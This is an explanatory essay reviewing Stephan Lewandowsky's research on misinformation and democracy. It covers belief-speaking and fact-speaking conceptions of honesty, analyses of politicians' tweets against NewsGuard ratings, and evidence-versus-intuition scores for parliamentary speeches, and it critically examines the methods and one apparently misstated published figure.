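# Stephan Lewandowsky on honesty, truth and the epistemic integrity of democracy

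## How can a false statement count as honest, and why would that matter to democracy?

Stephan Lewandowsky is a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol who studies why people believe false information and why they often keep relying on it after it has been corrected. In recent years he has applied this work to politics. He and various co-authors argue that democracy depends on knowledge citizens share, that false information erodes that knowledge, and that part of the problem is what people now mean when they call a politician honest.

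Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation spread deliberately. A confused neighbour who tells a voter that the polling station closes at five, when it closes at eight, is spreading misinformation. A campaign worker who tells the voter the same thing to keep them at home is also spreading disinformation. The effect on the listener's mind is the same either way, so *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2023) uses the broader term, "misinformation", throughout.

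### What citizens need to know in common

*Misinformation and the epistemic integrity of democracy* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that democracy relies on a shared body of knowledge. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", and a democracy has epistemic integrity when its citizens share enough reliable knowledge, above all about elections and the evidence behind policies, for the system to work.

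Knowledge about elections keeps the peace because the losing side will step aside if it trusts the count and expects a fair chance next time. In *Disinformation campaigns are undermining democracy*, a post on the University of Bristol's blog, Lewandowsky and John Cook, a co-author of the 2023 paper, explain that people have to know that power will change hands peacefully when an incumbent loses. Citizens can know this without knowing much about economics or virology.

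The epistemic theory of democracy gives a different reason why knowledge about policy matters. It holds that part of the case for letting everyone vote is that a large and varied group tends to decide better than a single ruler, because people's independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Mistakes that a campaign has planted all lean the same way, so a crowd that shares them loses this advantage. Scholars dispute the theory, as Joshua Benton notes in Nieman Lab's *How big a threat does misinformation pose to democracy?* (2023). Critics charge that it undermines itself, or that it makes the case for democracy depend on a risky bet about knowledge. The philosopher Michael Hannon argues in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* that both charges fail.

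Lewandowsky's argument about elections doesn't need the theory, because someone who values democracy simply for treating people as equals still has reason to want losers to accept a fair count. His argument about policy depends more on the theory, and Lewandowsky and his co-authors grant that false claims about science damage democracy "in a more indirect manner" than a lie about an election.

Organised campaigns have attacked both kinds of knowledge. Lewandowsky and Cook write that the fossil fuel industry understood the environmental consequences of burning its products by the 1960s at the latest, then spent decades funding organisations that denied them. Some of the same political operatives later promoted disinformation about COVID-19. In Lewandowsky and Cook's view, suspicion of government remedies links the two subjects. These campaigners see both a carbon price and a lockdown as attacks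 on liberty, and discrediting the science is one way to stop such policies.

The campaigners attack people too. Climate scientists have received hate mail, vexatious complaints and frivolous freedom-of-information requests, and election workers have faced false accusations of fraud. By 2023 the targets included researchers who study misinformation. Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman from Ohio, issued sweeping subpoenas and portrayed the researchers as part of a censorship conspiracy, and several prominent ones cut back their public work. This is arguably the most worrying part of the argument, because a society can recover from false beliefs as long as someone can check them, and these attacks target the people who do the checking.

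The 2020 US presidential election is the clearest case. On election day, nearly 75% of Republicans regarded the result as legitimate, according to the political scientists Arceneaux and Truex. Within days, as Donald Trump stepped up his claims of fraud, the share fell to around 40%. Sixty-two courts rejected the legal challenges, yet in August 2023 nearly 70% of Republican voters still questioned Joe Biden's win. In December 2020, 28% of American conservatives did not support a peaceful transfer of power, compared with 3% of liberals. That attitude is understandable if they believed the fraud claims, since few people would willingly hand power to a party they thought had stolen it. When Congress met on 6 January 2021 to certify the result, Senator Ted Cruz cited a poll in which 39% of the public called the election "rigged". He was using public doubts that the false claims had helped to create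 as a reason to doubt the result.

These polls do not isolate the effect of Trump's words, since the losing side in an election tends to be suspicious anyway. It also remains unclear whether misinformation causes political breakdown or is a symptom of it. In *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making* (2023), Lewandowsky and his co-authors accept that democratic societies can withstand some rumours and outright lies. They argue that the danger begins when invented facts undermine the public's shared reality, but they give no way to tell when that happens.

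### The honest liar

Voters say they want honest politicians. Yet Washington Post fact-checkers counted 30,573 false or misleading claims by Trump during his first term, and about 75% of Republicans called him honest in an NBC poll of April 2018. Lewandowsky's 2020 book chapter *Willful Construction of Ignorance* cites a Quinnipiac University poll of November 2018 in which 77% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats called him honest. Lewandowsky and Garcia, in *The role of epistemic drift in online civic discourse about science* (2026), report that Trump's voters considered him honest by a margin of three to one in most surveys.

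*Beyond Misinformation* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook, 2017) describes an experiment suggesting that not knowing the claims were false does not fully explain these voters' attitudes. Swire and colleagues showed a large sample of people statements Trump had made during the primary campaign, half of them true and half false, then affirmed the true ones and corrected the false ones. Everyone's beliefs became more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters. But among his supporters, the size of this change was unrelated to their feelings about him or their intention to vote for him.

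Lewandowsky argues that people apply two different standards of honesty. Under the first, belief-speaking, honesty means sincerely expressing one's beliefs and feelings, whether or not they are accurate. Under the second, fact-speaking, it means seeking accurate information and updating one's beliefs in response.

Suppose a candidate tells a rally that crime in the city has doubled since the new mayor took office, when police figures show a slight fall. She has never looked at the figures, but she believes the frightening stories she has heard from residents. Her remark is honest by the standard of belief-speaking because she said what she thought. It is not honest by the standard of fact-speaking because she made no effort to check whether it was true. If she had instead relied on police figures that she had studied carefully but that contained an error, and had withdrawn the remark as soon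 as the police corrected them, it would still have been false, but it would have counted as honest by the standard of fact-speaking.

The second version of the story shows why we need to treat honesty and truth separately. Truth is a quality of claims that match the state of the world, while honesty is a quality of people and has to do with their integrity and their wish to avoid deceiving others. In *When liars are considered honest* (2024), Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues make this distinction and then divide each concept in two. People can judge honesty by fact-speaking or by belief-speaking, and they can try to reach truth through evidence or through intuition. The distinction between evidence and intuition builds on Garrett and Weeks's *Epistemic beliefs' role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation* (2017).

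The distinction between falsehood and dishonesty is hard to apply consistently. Lewandowsky and his co-authors say that Trump's claim that vaccines cause autism cannot count as honest from a fact-speaking perspective because it is false. Under the definition in Lasser and colleagues, the reason should be that Trump did not look for accurate information or change his mind in response to it. The two tests give the same result for a claim as thoroughly debunked as this one, but their results would differ for a claim that experts themselves had got wrong.

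### Where the idea came from

In 2017 Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook argued that "misinformation" was too weak a word for the problem. A correction can fix a mistaken belief, but they thought a sizable part of the American public had adopted an "alternative epistemology", a different set of rules for deciding what counts as knowledge.

The 2020 chapter recast this as a contrast between two ontologies, or views of what truth is. Lewandowsky compared Trump's falsehoods with the claims about weapons of mass destruction that the American and British governments used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those governments misled the public, but they compiled dossiers, appealed to intelligence and accepted that Iraq either had the weapons or did not. When the official search found none, President Bush accepted the finding. By contrast, when challenged, Trump's counsellor Kellyanne Conway defended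 a false claim about the size of the inauguration crowd as "alternative facts", and his lawyer Rudy Giuliani declared that "truth isn't truth". Lewandowsky calls this extreme constructivism, the view that there is no reality apart from what people feel or assert. He traces a version of it to the "organic truth" of Nazi ideology, which people were supposed to find by inner reflection, though he does not go as far as calling Trump a fascist.

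A few quips from spokespeople are weak evidence for a theory of truth. Conway and Giuliani were trying to get through an interview, and we may learn little from what they said about what they or Trump's voters think reality is. The later papers make a more modest and more plausible claim about what listeners take as a sign of honesty.

Lewandowsky's group drew its terms from a 2023 paper on honest behaviour by Cooper and colleagues, published in a management journal. The paper's title names three components, which are "truth-seeking", "belief-speaking" and helping other people to understand the truth. The group kept "belief-speaking", replaced "truth-seeking" with "fact-speaking", and contrasted the two. Lasser and colleagues then looked for both in tweets by members of Congress, and the 2024 paper applied them to the puzzle of Trump's reputation.

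### Do voters see a liar as authentic?

Oliver Hahl, Minjae Kim and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan published the most direct early test in the *American Sociological Review* in 2018. They invented a student election between an incumbent and an outsider. Some participants read about an honest outsider and others about one who told a blatant lie and made a misogynistic remark. The researchers also varied whether the incumbent's legitimacy was in question. Then, as Scientific American reports, they gave everyone a personality test and told each person, at random, that their result matched either the incumbent's or the outsider's.

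Participants who thought they resembled the outsider, and who had read that the incumbent's legitimacy was in doubt, rated a lying outsider as more authentic than an honest one. This held for both women and men. When the incumbent had done nothing wrong, the liar seemed less authentic. In a separate survey, the researchers told 402 people that one of Trump's tweets calling global warming a hoax was definitively false. Trump's supporters were more likely than Hillary Clinton's to read the tweet as a challenge to the elite, and twice as likely to rate their own candidate as highly authentic. The political scientist Diana Mutz, who has studied Trump's supporters, found the idea interesting but told Scientific American she would hesitate to generalise from hypothetical student governments to the American public.

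Lewandowsky cites this work in support, and it does show that lying can raise a politician's standing, but it explains the effect differently. On Lewandowsky's account, voters forgive a falsehood because the speaker seems to believe it. As MIT Sloan summarises the other theory, aggrieved voters may recognise that a candidate is *insincere* and still find him authentic, because by flouting the norm against lying he shows them that he too thinks the establishment illegitimate. The two explanations differ on what should happen when a politician is caught lying knowingly. His reputation for honesty should suffer if voters care about sincerity, but may not if the lie works as a protest.

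Huttunen and Lewandowsky (2026) come closest to testing this in *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy*. They ran four preregistered experiments, three in Britain and one in the United States, with 1,537 participants in total. Each participant read about a person who judges honesty either by sincerity or by accuracy, and agreed to answer from that person's point of view. Participants then read about a fictitious politician, Mr Smith, who either respected democratic norms or violated them by being dishonest, inciting violence and trying to expand his power. The researchers separately varied whether he told the truth or lied, for example by using fabricated data.

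Participants who took the sincerity view were more willing to accept the norm violations, as Lewandowsky's theory predicts. But people tolerated the violations less when Mr Smith lied. That fits the sincerity account better than the protest account, although Hahl and his co-authors expect a lie to help a politician when the political system is in doubt, and nothing in the story cast doubt on it. Two other predictions failed. People who preferred sincerity did not view a sincere politician more favourably than an accurate one, and they tolerated a sincere politician who broke the norms but did not view him favourably.

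The design also limits the conclusions one can draw. Mr Smith always matched the participant's assigned view. People in the sincerity condition read about a man who speaks his mind whatever the evidence, and people in the accuracy condition read about one who sticks to verifiable facts. The difference in tolerance could therefore come from the standard people applied or from the kind of politician they were judging. Because participants were answering as somebody else, some may also have reported what they imagined that person would tolerate.

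The polls could have other explanations. Some people may tolerate a false claim because they think its gist is true, a possibility that Lewandowsky and his co-authors leave open. Others may be expressing support for their side. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. The answer was obvious, yet 26% of highly educated Trump supporters picked the wrong photograph, compared with 11% of less educated ones. Schaffner and Luks concluded that people were knowingly giving a false answer to show support. People who call Trump "honest" in a telephone poll could be doing the same. This probably doesn't explain everything, because Graham and Yair found that false beliefs about the 2020 election persisted under conditions known to reduce such answers.

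### Who decides what is false?

The argument so far assumes that somebody can tell misinformation from the rest. In *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) say researchers assume this far too easily. They argue that many claims are impossible to verify, and that scientists and fact-checkers disagree with one another and may share a bias when they do agree. If researchers have no reliable method for establishing falsehood, then a finding that some trait predicts "belief in misinformation" may only mean that it predicts belief in things the researchers dislike. Uscinski and his colleagues worry that the field could be used to stigmatise opponents. They point out that the people it finds most misinformed tend to be libertarians and conservatives, whose politics differ from the researchers' own. They cite two papers at that point,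 including Lewandowsky's on epistemic integrity.

Their remedy is for researchers to claim less, saying only that fact-checkers dispute a statement or that it conflicts with a scientific consensus, and leaving open whether it is false. They add that people who believe such statements need not be indifferent to truth. The Blog of the APA's *Science denial from post truth to post trust* (2026) raises a related objection to the "post-truth" diagnosis, and its title suggests looking at trust instead. Someone who rejects a vaccine because she distrusts the health authorities may still care a great deal about the facts.

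Lewandowsky and several co-authors answered critics of this kind in 2024. They accept that facts alone cannot settle many disputes, but they argue that researchers can often identify falsehoods and can sometimes show that a speaker meant to deceive. Their best evidence is what people say when lying carries a penalty. On the day that most networks called the 2020 election for Biden, Giuliani publicly declared it "an absolute fraud". Ten days later, when a federal judge in Pennsylvania questioned him about one of Trump's lawsuits, he said, "This is not a fraud case." Internal documents can also help show an intent to deceive. Tobacco companies privately knew of the link between smoking and lung cancer while publicly disputing it, and emails from Fox News showed that senior executives and hosts did not believe the allegations about voting machines that the network was broadcasting. Lewandowsky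 and his co-authors also point to software that identifies deceptive texts by their wording. One program was right 67% of the time on texts by people told either to lie or to be honest, compared with 52% for human judges.

The court records and internal documents convincingly refute the claim that disinformation is merely a name for views one dislikes. They are much less useful for the field's routine research, because litigation takes years and produces evidence about only a handful of prominent lies. A study of millions of posts has to rely on ratings of websites or the verdicts of fact-checkers, and Uscinski and his co-authors criticize this reliance. A program that is wrong a third of the time also can't justify calling a particular person a liar.

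A listener who judges honesty by sincerity alone has little way to catch a politician who fakes it, because she cannot see what he believes. But evidence that he knowingly lied shows dishonesty whether the standard is sincerity or accuracy. Showing Giuliani's two statements side by side might therefore sway a voter who would dismiss a fact-check, because it challenges Giuliani's sincerity as well as his accuracy.

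### Sincerity and conviction have their place

Huttunen and Lewandowsky describe belief-speaking and fact-speaking as the two ends of a continuum, so more of one means less of the other. Cooper and colleagues' title suggests that they are parts of one virtue, which matches everyday usage. A minister who recites correct statistics while privately convinced that they are wrong is not being honest, and neither is one who sincerely repeats whatever he has heard. Most people would want both sincerity and care from someone they called honest. Lewandowsky's argument does not require the two to be opposed, only that sincerity has become sufficient for some voters.

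Lewandowsky and colleagues say that healthy debate involves both kinds of speech, because political views express values as well as facts. Their examples of belief-speaking include the tweet "Frankly I don't think they understand how serious this problem is," which is a legitimate thing to say in a democracy. People sometimes have to decide a question by conviction. COMPAS is a program that helps American judges estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score were equally likely to reoffend. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the program wrongly flagged Black defendants more than twice as often as white ones. When the underlying rates of reoffending differ between groups, no program can be fair in both senses. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and more data cannot settle that choice.

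Relying on conviction becomes a problem when evidence could settle the question, such as whether a vaccine causes autism. In practice, a single statement often involves both facts and values. A voter who says that the 2020 election was illegitimate may mean that officials miscounted the votes, or that the press treated one candidate unfairly, which is partly a value judgement. The August 2023 poll can be used to separate these meanings roughly. Nearly 70% of Republican voters questioned Biden's win, and more than half of those said that there was solid evidence against it. So at least a third of the party's voters were making a false factual claim.

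## How is belief-speaking measured, and does it go with sharing poor sources?

On Lewandowsky's account, a politician who thinks honesty means speaking his mind has less reason to care where his information comes from, so belief-speaking should go with sharing poor sources. Lewandowsky, Jana Lasser and their colleagues tested this on Twitter (now X). They first counted how often politicians linked to unreliable websites, then looked at the language that came with the links.

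### Who links to unreliable sites?

Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, collected tweets that current and former members of the US Congress and the German and British parliaments posted between January 2016 and March 2022. They judged 3.4 million tweets by the websites the tweets linked to, using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites.

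NewsGuard gives each site a score from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. It earns another 35 for correcting errors, separating news from opinion and avoiding deceptive headlines. The last 25 points are for openness about ownership, advertising, management and authorship. A site below 60 counts as untrustworthy. A site that lost only the 22 points for false content would still have 78, above that cutoff. Each article gets its site's score, however accurate or inaccurate the article itself is.

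Of the links Republicans shared, 3.86% went to untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.43% for Democrats. The gap grew as the Republican share rose from 2.4% in 2016–2018 to 5.5% in 2020–2022, while the Democratic share stayed at 0.4%. Over the same period, the average score of the sites Republicans linked to fell from 89.9 to 85.2, while the Democratic average rose slightly from 94.2 to 94.8. Most Republican links still went to sites that NewsGuard considers sound.

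In Germany, the conservative CDU/CSU sent 0.18% of its links to untrustworthy sites and the centre-left SPD 0.03%. In Britain, the Conservatives sent 0.25% and Labour 0.05%. These gaps are tiny, rest on very few links and did not widen. Lasser and colleagues call the problem "a uniquely American dilemma", which is fair only for mainstream parties. The far-right Alternative für Deutschland had a higher share of such links than the Republicans in both periods, although its share fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. The United States differs in that one of its two governing parties links to such sites fairly often, and increasingly so.

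According to a 2023 *Correction* to the paper, the researchers had used only the latest 3,200 tweets from each account, not all of them as they had written. This might have distorted the trend, because 3,200 tweets might cover just the last year or two for a politician who tweets constantly, and the data for 2016 would then come mainly from quieter accounts. But an analysis of all the tweets gave much the same results. The Republican increase also appeared when the researchers replaced NewsGuard with a second list of site ratings.

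The links give an incomplete picture. NewsGuard had rated the sites behind 46.5% of the links from Congress and 39.2% of those from the British parliament (excluding links to social media and search engines). The ratings also miss false claims that politicians make in their own words and any YouTube videos they share.

Ordinary users show a similar partisan difference. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* covers seven platforms in January 2024 and finds that conservative users tended to share lower-quality news on each. But politicians may have influence out of proportion to their numbers. In the University of Bristol's *New research shows U.S. Republican politicians increasingly spread news on social media*, Lewandowsky describes their behaviour as "a kind of compass of what is socially acceptable".

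### Turning a way of speaking into a number

For their 2023 paper, Lasser and colleagues gathered about 4.5 million tweets by members of Congress from 2011 to 2022. Dropping the short ones left 3.9 million. They needed a way to score each tweet for belief-speaking and fact-speaking.

The researchers began by listing words that seemed typical of each conception of honesty, such as "feel" and "opinion" for belief-speaking and "evidence" and "examine" for fact-speaking. Software then suggested related words, bringing the total to 98. About 50 people recruited online rated how well each word fitted each conception. They agreed with the researchers about 61 words and moved 13 to the other list, including "claim", which the researchers had considered fact-speaking. The researchers removed the other 24, including "honestly", because they did not clearly fit either list. That left 37 words for each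 conception.

Most tweets are too short to contain many of these words, so instead of counting them, the researchers used a method called distributed dictionary representation. It relies on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers calculated one average vector for the 37 belief-speaking words, one for the 37 fact-speaking words, and one for all the words in each tweet. They then used cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely the tweet's average pointed in the same direction as each list's average.

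In an invented example with two numbers per vector, where real ones have hundreds, the belief-speaking list averages (0.9, 0.3), the fact-speaking list averages (0.2, 0.95), and a tweet averages (0.8, 0.5). Multiplying the tweet's numbers by the matching numbers for the belief-speaking list and adding the results gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.87. Dividing this by the lengths of the two vectors, about 0.949 and 0.943, gives a similarity of about 0.97. The same calculation for the fact-speaking list gives about 0.69, so this tweet is closer to belief-speaking.

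Longer tweets scored higher on both measures, and tweets got longer after Twitter doubled its character limit in 2017. The researchers therefore estimated the score expected for a tweet's length and subtracted it from the actual score. A corrected score of zero is average for a tweet of that length, and most politicians' averages lie within about 0.2 of zero.

The method can recognise a tweet as belief-speaking even if it contains none of the 37 words. But it measures style, and you can't infer much from style about whether a tweet is true or its author sincere. "The evidence proves that they stole the election" would probably score high on fact-speaking, and "I feel so proud of our nurses" on belief-speaking, though it isn't misinformation. Averaging the word vectors also discards word order and nearly all the effect of a "not". Because each word has only one vector, "judge", which is on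 the belief-speaking list, counts the same in a tweet about judging for oneself as in one about a judge.

### Do the scores match human judgement?

The researchers asked 50 people to rate 60 tweets, 30 from each party. They calculated the area under the curve, or AUC. For belief-speaking, this is the chance that a random tweet the raters called belief-speaking has a higher belief-speaking score than a random tweet they did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect measure would give 1. The AUC was 0.824 for belief-speaking and 0.772 for fact-speaking.

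That is respectable, but the test was easier than the real task. The researchers chose only tweets that scored in the top quarter on one measure and the bottom quarter on the other, or in the bottom quarter on both. This left out the many tweets in the middle and those that scored high on both.

A second test used the headlines and summaries of 809,271 New York Times articles. The researchers expected science articles to score highest in fact-speaking, opinion pieces to score highest in belief-speaking, and political news to fall in between. They were right about science and opinion, but political news scored lowest on both measures. Science articles were also above average in belief-speaking, at 0.009 compared with 0.013 for opinion pieces. The two scores may therefore overlap in what they measure. Both lists are full of words about thinking and arguing ("consider", "suppose", "evaluate",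 "question"), which may seldom appear in short summaries of political events.

Between 2011–2013 and 2019–2022, the average belief-speaking score rose by about 0.05 in both parties, and the average fact-speaking score by about 0.04. The rise was clearest after the late 2016 election. Lasser and colleagues suggest that arguments about "fake news" led to both more claims based on belief and more factual corrections. Politicians may also have shifted from announcing events on Twitter to arguing there, which would raise both scores without any change in their idea of honesty.

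The choice of accounts may also have contributed to the change. The researchers started from lists of people who served in Congress from 2015 onwards and collected their older tweets, including any from before they took office, so some of the change could reflect people moving into a more prominent and combative job. The data therefore show that politicians' language changed, but are weak evidence that politicians came to prefer sincerity to accuracy.

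Republicans and Democrats had similar average scores for belief-speaking, though Democrats used more of it on climate change, gun violence and COVID-19.

### How strong is the link with poor sources?

The relationship between belief-speaking and source quality differed by party. When Republicans used more belief-speaking, they tended to link to sites with lower NewsGuard scores. Lasser and colleagues report in their abstract that "an increase in belief speaking of 10%" goes with a drop of 12.8 points for Republicans. Lewandowsky and Lasser (2023) repeat the figure for a general audience in *New research helps explain why many Republicans see Donald Trump as honest*. The figure would mean that a slight change in wording goes with a large drop in source quality.

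The figure appears to be ten times too large. It comes from a regression that predicts the NewsGuard score from the two language scores, the politician's party and the combinations of these, while allowing for differences between individual politicians. The researchers rescaled the NewsGuard score to run from 0 to 1, and the coefficient for Republican belief-speaking is −0.128. This means a rise of one full unit in similarity goes with a drop of 12.8 points, so a rise of 0.1 goes with a drop of about 1.3 points.

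Other readings of "10%" don't produce the published figure of 12.8 points either. Ten per cent of the whole range from −1 to 1 is 0.2, which would mean about 2.6 points. Ten per cent of a tweet's own score means little when the average score is zero. The published figure would also imply NewsGuard scores above the maximum of 100. The model predicts a score of about 87 for a Republican tweet with average language. If a 0.1 increase in belief-speaking lowered the predicted score by 12.8 points, a tweet with a belief-speaking score of −0.1 would have a predicted score just above 100, and some tweets have belief-speaking scores far below −0.1.

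The paper's supplement supports the same conclusion. There, Lasser and colleagues compared whole accounts and found that a full unit of belief-speaking went with a drop of 29 points among Republicans, or 2.9 points for a tenth of a unit. The journal does not seem to have issued a correction, and the abstract in the University of Bristol's repository still contains the 12.8 figure.

The table below converts the printed coefficients into the change in NewsGuard points when one score rises by 0.1 and the other is at its average. The bottom two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the researchers scored the text of 261,765 linked articles instead of the tweets.

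| Rise of 0.1 in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-speaking in the tweet | no clear change | −1.3 |
| Fact-speaking in the tweet | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Belief-speaking in the linked article | −0.7 | −6.1 |
| Fact-speaking in the linked article | +0.3 | +1.4 |

The link between Republican belief-speaking and lower scores is statistically robust. It kept its direction when the researchers randomly deleted a fifth of the keywords, repeating this 100 times, and when they used two other sets of word vectors. The Democratic result for fact-speaking in tweets is less secure, because it disappeared with one of those sets. The Republican pattern is much stronger in articles than in tweets, although a difference of 0.1 is probably larger for an article, since averaging hundreds of words leaves less variation.

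For tweets, however, the link is small. Republican belief-speaking rose by about 0.05 over the decade, which would correspond to a drop of roughly 0.7 points in the score. The rise in fact-speaking would offset about half of that. Yet the average Republican score fell by nearly five points between 2016–2018 and 2020–2022. Even if belief-speaking caused politicians to share worse sources, the change in their tweets' language would explain little of the decline.

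The same mistake may lie behind another claim in the paper. Lasser and colleagues write that when Republicans use fact-speaking, the quality of what they share rises to nearly the Democratic level. But by the printed coefficients, a Republican tweet with a high fact-speaking score of 0.2 and average belief-speaking would still link to a site rated about five points lower than a Democratic tweet with the same scores would.

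### Is it only Republicans?

The abstract also limits the belief-speaking result to Republicans, but that limit depends partly on which site ratings are used. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second list, which they compiled from academic sources and fact-checking sites, rating each site's accuracy from 1 to 5. With these ratings, belief-speaking went with lower accuracy in both parties, and the slope for Democrats was about two-thirds as steep as for Republicans. The Democratic pattern also appears weakly in the article texts.

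The difference may come from how the two lists rate good sites. The second list gives scientific sources a 5 and mainstream news a 4, while NewsGuard may give both nearly full marks. A Democrat who links to a newspaper when speaking from conviction and to a scientific journal when citing evidence would show a drop on the second list and hardly any on NewsGuard, without spreading misinformation in either case.

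The two lists agreed closely about which sites were unreliable, scoring 0.84 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. This answers the worry that the findings reflect one company's quirks. It doesn't fully answer Uscinski and his colleagues' point about shared bias, because fact-checkers also compiled much of the second list. But a shared bias against conservative sites would not by itself explain why Republicans linked to those sites more often over the years, or why they did so more when they used belief-speaking.

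### Or is it hostility?

Lasser and colleagues call belief-speaking a possible "gateway" to sharing poor information, but they also offer another explanation, in which it is a by-product of partisan attacks. Earlier work by Osmundsen and colleagues suggests that partisans share dubious news because they want to attack the other side, and that the harshest material about Democrats appears mostly in low-quality outlets. A Republican who wants to attack Democrats will then end up linking to those outlets, and may use the language of belief because he is angry.

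To compare the two explanations, the researchers averaged each politician's scores for belief-speaking, negative emotional language and NewsGuard ratings. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables is accounted for by a third. Among Republicans, negative language accounted for 67% of the relationship between belief-speaking and sharing poor sources, and the remainder was not statistically significant. When the researchers reversed the roles, belief-speaking accounted for only 8% of the relationship between negative language and sharing poor sources, and that 8% was not statistically significant.

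This favours hostility as the explanation, as the researchers acknowledge, though they consider the question open. All the data are correlational, so they can't establish which came first. The software also detects negative words whatever their target, so a tweet mourning hurricane victims counts as negative. Still, if hostility is the main cause, persuading politicians to care more about evidence may do little, since they already have a reason to prefer the worse source.

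### Do voters mind?

Lasser and colleagues found no sign that voters punish politicians for sharing poor sources. In states that Trump won in 2020, Republican members of Congress had an average NewsGuard score of 87.7, against 88.6 in states that Biden won. Among Republicans, the quality of shared links was unrelated to Trump's share of the state's vote. Lewandowsky and Lasser suggest that misleading the public does not lose politicians votes, perhaps because many people take belief-speaking as a sign of honesty.

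The comparison is weak evidence. It compares the links that members of Congress shared with the votes for a presidential candidate, so it does not test whether any of those members lost votes. Many voters will never have seen the tweets. A proper test would compare politicians' own election results with what their voters saw, and would include those voters' ratings of the politician's honesty. The researchers had no such ratings, so they cannot show whether belief-speaking made anyone seem more honest.

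## Has political speech moved from evidence to intuition, and does that harm democracy?

The tweets that Lasser and colleagues studied go back only to 2011, so they cannot show how politicians spoke before social media. To look further back, Lewandowsky and his co-authors studied parliamentary speeches. They also asked a different question, whether politicians pursue truth through evidence or intuition, rather than what politicians take honesty to be. Lewandowsky and Garcia call the long shift in political speech from evidence towards intuition "epistemic drift", and they see it as a common link between polarisation, inequality and threats to democracy.

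The researchers changed their question more than their measure. They built the new word lists from much the same starting words as the old ones, including "evidence", "fact", "feel" and "common sense". Lewandowsky and Garcia also treat honesty and truth as interchangeable "for brevity".

### How the EMI score works

Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, gave each speech a score called EMI, for "evidence minus intuition". Using the same dictionary method as in the tweet study, they measured each speech's similarity to a list of 49 evidence words, such as "data" and "proof", and to a list of 35 intuition words, such as "believe" and "gut". They adjusted both similarities for length and then standardised them, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for all speeches. Finally, they subtracted the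 intuition score from the evidence score. A speech that is 0.5 standard deviations above average on evidence and 0.3 below average on intuition has an EMI of 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

Because the scores are standardised, zero means that a speech has the usual balance of the two styles, not equal amounts of each. Lewandowsky and Garcia write that recent congressional speeches relied primarily on intuition, but the negative scores show only that these speeches leaned further towards intuition than the average speech since 1879.

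The intuition list also contains many words that have little to do with intuition. Eleven of the 35 are about deceit or fakery, including "lies", "phony", "bogus" and "dishonest". A senator who accuses an opponent of lying will therefore tend to get a lower score, even if she has good evidence. One of Lewandowsky and Garcia's examples of a low-scoring speech dismisses a colleague's "howl" about wheat prices. One of their high-scoring examples tells a senator who has not read a committee's report to stop blaming the committee, and offers no evidence about any policy. The score may partly reflect whether a speech is quarrelsome or administrative.

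The researchers asked 156 people to rate 592 passages, and the score agreed fairly well with their judgements of which were evidence-based (AUC 0.79). Agreement was excellent for speeches from 1959 to 2008 (0.90 to 0.94) but close to chance in three of the early decades (about 0.6). The decline since the 1970s is therefore better supported than any comparison with the nineteenth century.

### The fall in Congress

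Aroyehun and colleagues scored 8.4 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. The average evidence-minus-intuition (EMI) score was fairly stable until the 1940s, then rose to a peak of 0.36 in 1975–76. Since then it has fallen by about 0.03 per two-year session, reaching the lowest level on record. The total fall is large by historical standards, at more than four times the standard deviation of the session averages. Both parties followed this pattern, although Republicans dropped more steeply in the last session, to a median of −0.75 compared with −0.44 for Democrats.

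A shift in the topics discussed does not explain the trend. The trend looked much the same when the researchers gave every topic equal weight, and Lewandowsky and Garcia report that all but one of 20 policy areas, international affairs, had the peak in the 1970s. Changes in word meanings don't seem to explain it either, since the researchers got a similar curve after training separate word vectors for each two-decade period.

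A change in the purpose of speeches is harder to rule out. The cable network C-SPAN began broadcasting the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, which gave members a reason to address viewers at home instead of one another. Aroyehun and colleagues add that party leaders influence who gets to speak and that presidents have taken over some of Congress's power. The cameras arrived after the decline began, so they can't have started it, but they could have kept it going. If members now use the floor for performance and argue over the details elsewhere, speeches would lose evidence-based language even if lawmakers relied on evidence as much as ever. The tweets give some reason to suspect this, because fact-speaking and belief-speaking on Twitter rose by nearly the same amount between 2011 and 2022, while EMI on the floor kept falling.

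Lewandowsky and Garcia suggest that Ronald Reagan may have begun the shift from evidence to intuition with his folksy storytelling. They also point to his 1987 decision to rescind the "fairness doctrine", which had required broadcasters to give time to contrasting views. Partisan media grew afterwards, and politicians had more to gain from addressing only their own side. Nobody has tested this account, and the doctrine ended more than a decade after evidence-based language peaked.

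### Other parliaments

Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026), in *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*, extended the work to 15 million speech segments from 1946 to 2025. They count seven countries by treating West Germany and reunified Germany as two. The others are the United States, Italy, Iceland, Poland and Turkey. Over half the segments are American.

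For this study they combined word similarity with three small language models' ratings of how far each passage relied on evidence or on intuition. The new score matched human ratings slightly better than the old one, with an AUC of 0.825 against 0.791. But the researchers tested it on the same 592 passages from Congress, all in English, so it is unclear how well it works in Turkish or Icelandic.

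The results do not show a general drift from evidence to intuition. EMI rose steadily in Iceland and swung up and down in Italy. In Poland and Turkey it rose after the change of regime and has fallen in recent years.

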